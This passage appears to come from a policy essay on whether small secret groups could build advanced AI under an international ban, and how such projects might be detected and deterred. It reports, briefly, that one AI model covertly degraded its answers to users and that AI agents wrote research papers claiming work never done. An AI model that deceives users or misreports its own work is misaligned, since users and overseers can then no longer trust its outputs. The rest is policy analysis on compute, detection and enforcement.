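Very small teams sometimes invent efficient methods. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, working alone at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published a model with 7 million weights that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, and beat some models thousands of times its size. But it solves only the kinds of puzzle it has been trained on, and it cannot write a sentence. Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed Muon, a more efficient way of adjusting a model's weights, on models small enough to train on eight H100s in under an hour. Moonshot, a company with far more chips, later used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, but had to fix an instability that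 appeared in larger runs.

### Where new methods come from

To find out how much computing power such inventions take, Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the operations for every model trained in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

About half of the innovations took less hardware to develop than eight H100s, half of what the draft agreement would let anyone own. About half also took no more compute than training GPT-2, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could repeat them all in just over a day.

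A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training. They were mostly faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so researchers could check the results without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, which spreads training across machines, required hardware equal to about fifty H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably would not dramatically slow the discovery of better methods.

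The main objection is that these 36 innovations are the ones that succeeded. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, and he acknowledges that this leaves out failed attempts and later tests at scale. Before Meta or DeepSeek adopted an innovation, it was one of thousands of published suggestions, and working out which were worth using in large models took large computers. Small tests can also understate a gain that grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer. In that case, a small laboratory would still have picked the right design but underestimated the gain.

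This objection is strongest against a group that hopes to overtake the big companies. A group planning a run of 10^23 FLOP only needs to know what works at that size, and it can test ideas in runs a tenth or a hundredth as large.

New ideas may be taking more compute to develop. In Barnett's data, the compute behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out innovations that needed almost none. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s. The trend could mean that discoveries needing little compute are running out. It could also mean that researchers use whatever chips they have, in which case a shortage would lead them to use chips more sparingly.

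### Can AI replace the missing experts?

The most favourable evidence comes from AI companies, which have the best models and plenty of chips. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had created an automated "research intern", and it hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). In November it published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents in its own laboratories. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. The second result matters for a small group because monitoring a run is one of the skills that Meta's engineers had to learn on the job.

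The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, and OpenAI said people were still central to the work. Top researchers ran up as much as $23,000 a day in charges for coding agents. At that rate, ten people would spend $30 million in about four months.

AI systems have done worse at inventing training methods. In October, for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye gave frontier models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a new training technique the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic likewise judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 remained well below its own researchers and engineers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain why such gaps matter. It models research as a set of interdependent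 tasks, so the tasks only humans can do hold up the rest, however cheaply AI does its share.

Most of these results involve closed models, which a group under a ban might be unable to use because the models' owners can refuse to help. *Behold Mythos!* says Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that, without telling the user, weakened its answers about building highly capable AI. Anthropic changed this after researchers complained, but a government could order something similar.

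The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models could supply the know-how. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 engineering problems in AI research, each with a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. They scored results on a scale up to 1, where 0 meant no improvement on the starting program. Taking the best of three tries, the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged 0.757, close to GPT-5.5's 0.772 and Claude Opus 4.7's top score of 0.790. GLM-5.2 cost $33 a task, compared with about $90 for Opus. A downloadable model was therefore nearly as good as the best closed ones of mid-2026 at the kind of engineering a small group would need most. But all seven models mostly combined known techniques, and only 3 of the 252 best solutions counted as new.

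Open-weight models did much worse on longer and less defined work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Into the Unknown*) asked nine models to carry out follow-up studies that scientists had proposed, mostly in physics, chemistry and computing. None of the 135 papers the models produced met the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because they reported work that was never done or numbers that contradicted the records. The 21 papers that passed this check all came from three closed models, while all 45 papers from the three open-weight models failed it. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the model with the most passes, so the ranking may be a little unfair, but that would hardly explain why every open-weight paper failed.

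### Does research need chips or people more?

If AI could supply unlimited research labour, a group with few chips might still make rapid progress, or it might lack the chips to test its ideas. The outcome depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Extra labour can make up for missing compute when σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other when σ is below 1.

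Suppose labour and compute matter equally, and a group multiplies its labour by a hundred without adding any chips. In the standard formula, its research effort grows about 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, its effort almost doubles, and adding more labour would never take it past double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages:

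ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The second estimate was based on the assumption that researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models, which have become more expensive over time. It was about zero, which means that labour cannot replace compute at all.

The data aren't enough to show which version is right. They cover only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this share has changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

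Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might speed up its own development, argued in a 2025 post that a shortage of compute need not stop this acceleration early on. Researchers can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and abandon hopeless ones sooner. More efficient methods also let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this last gain because it assumes that frontier models grow as methods improve and that experiments must grow with them. If a ban stopped frontier models from growing, experiments would not have to grow either, so Davidson's argument may apply better to a small group than to a leading company.

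However, AI labour needs chips too. If a group with sixteen H100s runs a model like Kimi K2 Thinking as its researcher, the model takes up eight of them, leaving eight for experiments. Even at leading companies, AI doesn't yet seem to boost research enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that a one-point gain on a general capability index raises research productivity by about 9%, while its model requires 15% for such acceleration. The effect has been growing, though, and the calculation is very rough.

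### How much skill a group would still need

Running a downloaded model, or training it further for a narrow purpose, no longer takes much expertise. A few competent programmers could probably also train a modest new model by following a published recipe, with an AI system to write code and monitor the training run. They could test the model on public benchmarks as soon as it was ready. The IRA's engineers got similarly quick feedback on their work, which Aum's biologists lacked.

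Training a competitive model from scratch still seems to take people who have done it before. A group could not get that practice on sixteen chips, and today's AI systems can make up for only part of the missing experience. But Barnett's *The Closing Window* warns that limits on human researchers would matter far less once AI could do the research itself, perhaps on only a few chips. A ban that prevented better models would preserve some of the value of human experts.

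Until then, a group that relies on AI for its research needs at least one member who can tell when the reported results are wrong. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agents caught problems with the format and length of their training data but seldom checked whether the answers in it were correct. A hobbyist with some training might notice wrong answers, but a cult whose members are reluctant to question promising results would be less likely to.

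## How likely is a secret AI project to be discovered?

A group with the chips and skill it needs could still fail if the authorities find it first. The chance of discovery depends mainly on how many chips the project uses, how many people know about it and how long it lasts.

### What gives a project away

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. That is roughly as much as 100,000 American homes use. A site that size needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images.

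*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how such signs fade as a site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. Cooling towers look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres, since just 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have one. An experimental program that searches satellite images for data centres recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones.

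The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. Electricity records are also less helpful for finding smaller projects. Inspectors could check each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a hundred chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 chips. They took this figure from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But 10,000 H100s would have cost about $340 million when new. No small group could buy that many, so such a group would rarely be caught by satellite.

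The table lists the most useful clues at each cluster size. The last column shows how soon Scher and colleagues think governments could register all clusters of that size once an agreement took effect.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Main clues | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 megawatts | Buildings, power lines, heat, large staff | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment, power use, sales records | Day 1 |
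| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Sales records, suppliers, interviews | Day 10 |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Interviews, black-market informants, sting operations | Day 100 |
| Just over 16 | About 20 kilowatts | Owners' own reports, informants, sting operations | Year 2 |
| 8 | About 10 kilowatts | People and publications | Never, as the draft allows it |

The timetable looks optimistic for the smaller clusters. It relies heavily on owners reporting their chips or handing them over for payment, and the owners who do so are the ones most willing to obey.

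Sales records could help investigators find a group with several hundred chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a thousand clusters of a thousand chips each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that suppliers of the other specialised equipment data centres need can also provide leads.

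Authorities have a better chance of discovering a secret project if it rents its chips than if it owns them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would notify a government before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check for this notice before giving a developer access to chips. The system would at first cover only large training runs.

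The smallest clusters leave almost no physical evidence. Scher calls a cluster of about 8 H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable", because no known method could reliably find all such clusters in the world. Scher makes this judgement in passing and did not study the question in detail. Police might also still find a particular cluster through a tip, even if they could not find them all.

Finding eight chips would not prove much, because the draft agreement lets anyone own that many. Investigators would have to show that the owner had used them for forbidden research. Some rule-breakers, perhaps dissidents or hobbyists, would provide that evidence themselves by publishing their results or organising events. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks an AI inspectorate could do the same. But a cult that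 wanted its model only for itself would leave no such evidence.

Small projects may also want more computing power later. If they ran a new method on a large registered cluster, inspectors reviewing the training code could notice undeclared techniques.

### How investigators could reach the people involved

Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, but only eight are aimed at secret projects. Most of the others help inspectors watch organisations and chips they already know about. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful against secret projects.

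The model for paying whistleblowers is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An illegal AI project might have little money to seize, so a government would probably have to fund the rewards itself. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes can work even when a project uses only small clusters. The main weakness is that somebody who knows about the project has to want to report it.

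Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. An AI inspectorate could regularly interview former frontier researchers, and the draft agreement would also let it monitor where they work. These measures would miss people who had never worked at a known laboratory. Interviewees can also lie, and scientists have not shown that polygraphs screen people reliably.

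Financial investigators could look for payments for chips, rentals and salaries. Banks already have to check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering, so many of the necessary systems exist. These systems work best for large or unusual payments. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, which is an ordinary amount for a business to spend on equipment.

Once investigators suspect a secret project, an inspection can settle the question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No country has ever requested one. The draft AI agreement would require access within 24 hours, but only after all members of its governing council agreed, and it would allow at most 20 such inspections per country each year.

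Ordinary police with a search warrant would matter more against a small group. Research tends to leave notes and experiment records that a search can find. But the police need to know where to search and then act quickly. Japanese police had evidence of sarin next to Aum's compound four months before they raided it.

### How long can a group keep a secret?

Suppose each of a project's N members has the same chance, p, of exposing it in any one year, whether by informing on it or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that it stays secret for t years is:

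(1 − p)^(N × t)

If each member independently has a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, a group of 20 has a 55% chance of keeping its secret for three years, while a group of 200 has a 0.2% chance. The odds are about even after 69 person-years, or three years for a group of 23.

Short projects are much less likely to leak than long ones. If each person has a 1% chance per year of leaking the project, five people who spent a month modifying a downloaded model would have a 99.6% chance of keeping it secret. Twenty people who spent five years training a model with 10^24 FLOP on sixteen H100s would have a 37% chance.

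The chance of discovery depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured well. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt. Grimes wanted to test whether scientists could have hidden something like a faked moon landing. He took three real secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out, and worked out the lowest p that would fit.

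| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Grimes used the lowest figure and concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more people soon become untenable. He estimated that a moon landing hoax involving the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would almost certainly have been exposed within 3.7 years. His formula differs slightly from the one above because it caps the average at one leak a year, however large the group. For groups of a few dozen, the two formulas give nearly the same results.

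Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out. If many others stayed hidden, the true p is lower than Grimes estimated. Hagen also thinks the three cases are too different to support a general estimate. For instance, the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals.

Grimes's estimates of how many people knew are also doubtful. He counted everyone at the National Security Agency, but Robbins points out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017) that only hundreds or even tens of people might have known about the programme. This error makes p too low. By Grimes's method, p would be about 0.04% if 300 people had known and about 1% if only twelve had. Robbins also notes that the sample includes no conspiracies of 10 or 20 people, which matter most here.

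In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader, nmrqip (2016), found a mistake in how Grimes treated shrinking groups. In some of his graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point, and his later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses a formula that avoids the problem. The mistake did not affect his estimates of p or the results for groups of constant size.

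The next table applies the simple formula to a three-year project.

| Yearly p per member | 5 people | 20 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.025% (Grimes's highest) | 99.6% | 98.5% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 94% | 55% |
| 1% | 86% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 46% | 5% | practically zero |

A group of 20 would almost never give itself away at any of Grimes's estimated leak rates per person, but it almost always would at a rate of 5%. The evidence does not rule out 5% or Grimes's estimates, though his lowest ones look much too low for a group in which every member knows the secret.

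The value of p also depends on what members stand to gain or lose by talking. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by defecting. Insiders at the National Security Agency risked prison for talking, but under an AI ban the law would protect informants and perhaps pay them. If rewards raised p from 0.1% to 1%, a 20-person group's chance of staying secret for three years would fall from 94% to 55%. Rewards would probably work better on a startup's employees than on cult members, who may lose their home and family if they leave.

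Someone also has to take the informant seriously. Hagen lists confessions, some probably false, that officials and reporters largely ignored. People outside a group may also know its secret and keep quiet, like the scientists who heard about He Jiankui's gene-edited babies months before the announcement.

The model covers only leaks, so it understates the total risk of discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators also had a 20% chance each year of finding the project by themselves. A 20-person group whose members each had a 1% chance of leaking per year would then have a 28% chance of staying hidden for three years, instead of 55%.

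### Does the threat of prison deter people?

A ban can also deter people from starting. In theory, a would-be offender multiplies the length of the sentence by the chance of serving it. A 5% chance of 20 years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both come to one expected year.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on deterrence in 2013 and found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters many more people. These studies mostly concern ordinary crime, so they may not apply fully to AI researchers.

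If they do apply, the 20-year maximum in the Sanders–Casar bill would add little deterrence for someone confident of never being caught, as the owner of eight chips might be. Money for informants and investigators would probably deter more people than a longer sentence. The authorities can easily find companies, so even moderate penalties should stop most of them.

Scher's guess that a ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level relies on this kind of deterrence. Researchers would fear prison and disgrace, and investors would withdraw their money, but the strength of both effects would depend on how credible the enforcement was.

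Even if the guess is right, the ban would put off those who cared most about salaries, careers and staying out of prison. A larger share of the people who carried on would therefore think the law was wrong or expect AI to save the world. Some dissidents might welcome a trial for the publicity. A cut of 90% or more in total effort could thus leave most of the committed groups in place, though with fewer skilled people to recruit.

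The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher belongs, wants researchers to know that they could face arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer work. Similarly, in 1994 an international centre began funding peaceful research by former Soviet nuclear scientists to make it harder for other countries to hire them. Such offers would not win over believers, but they could keep believers from hiring the experts they lack.

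### What would the monitoring cost everyone else?

Nearly all the people being monitored would be innocent, so screening would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors screen 50,000 researchers, of whom 50 are breaking the law. If the screening catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent, it will flag 45 offenders and about 500 innocent people, who will make up more than 90% of those flagged.

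Some of the measures would also be very intrusive. For organisations that inspectors consider high-risk, Scher's list includes monitoring software on employees' devices, and secure workplaces where personal phones are banned. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Critics' most serious worry is that a system for tracking researchers and computers would help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could be misused, but argue that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom because a handful of people might control it. They propose limiting this risk by defining the new powers narrowly and having several countries oversee their use. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts publication of nuclear research.

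The comparison with superintelligence will persuade only readers who think somebody may build it soon. The point about existing surveillance is weaker, because critics of the plan may well object to that surveillance too. International oversight might restrain one government acting alone, but it would do less if the United States and China, which would lead the system, both wanted to misuse it.

Restrictions on research could also stop harmless work. One version of the draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would restrict all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning and into training methods designed for ordinary computers. That would affect many university scientists whose work is far from producing superintelligence. The narrower version by Scher and colleagues covers only work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement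 harder to verify, and it explicitly permits research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. But researchers often cannot predict where an idea will lead, so some would probably avoid permitted topics to be safe.

American courts might not accept such limits. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

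Monitoring could expose secrets that companies and governments want to protect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal sensitive information. Automated checks could reduce this problem if they reported only suspected violations, and Scher suggests having people review the details only when necessary. But developers would have to prove that the software was checking the right code, and someone might still fool it.

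Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend it partly as a way to avoid something more intrusive. They expect that without such limits, home computers could eventually train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Under their plan, governments would closely watch thousands of researchers so that they never had reason to watch everybody's computers. This would work only if the restrictions stopped the research.
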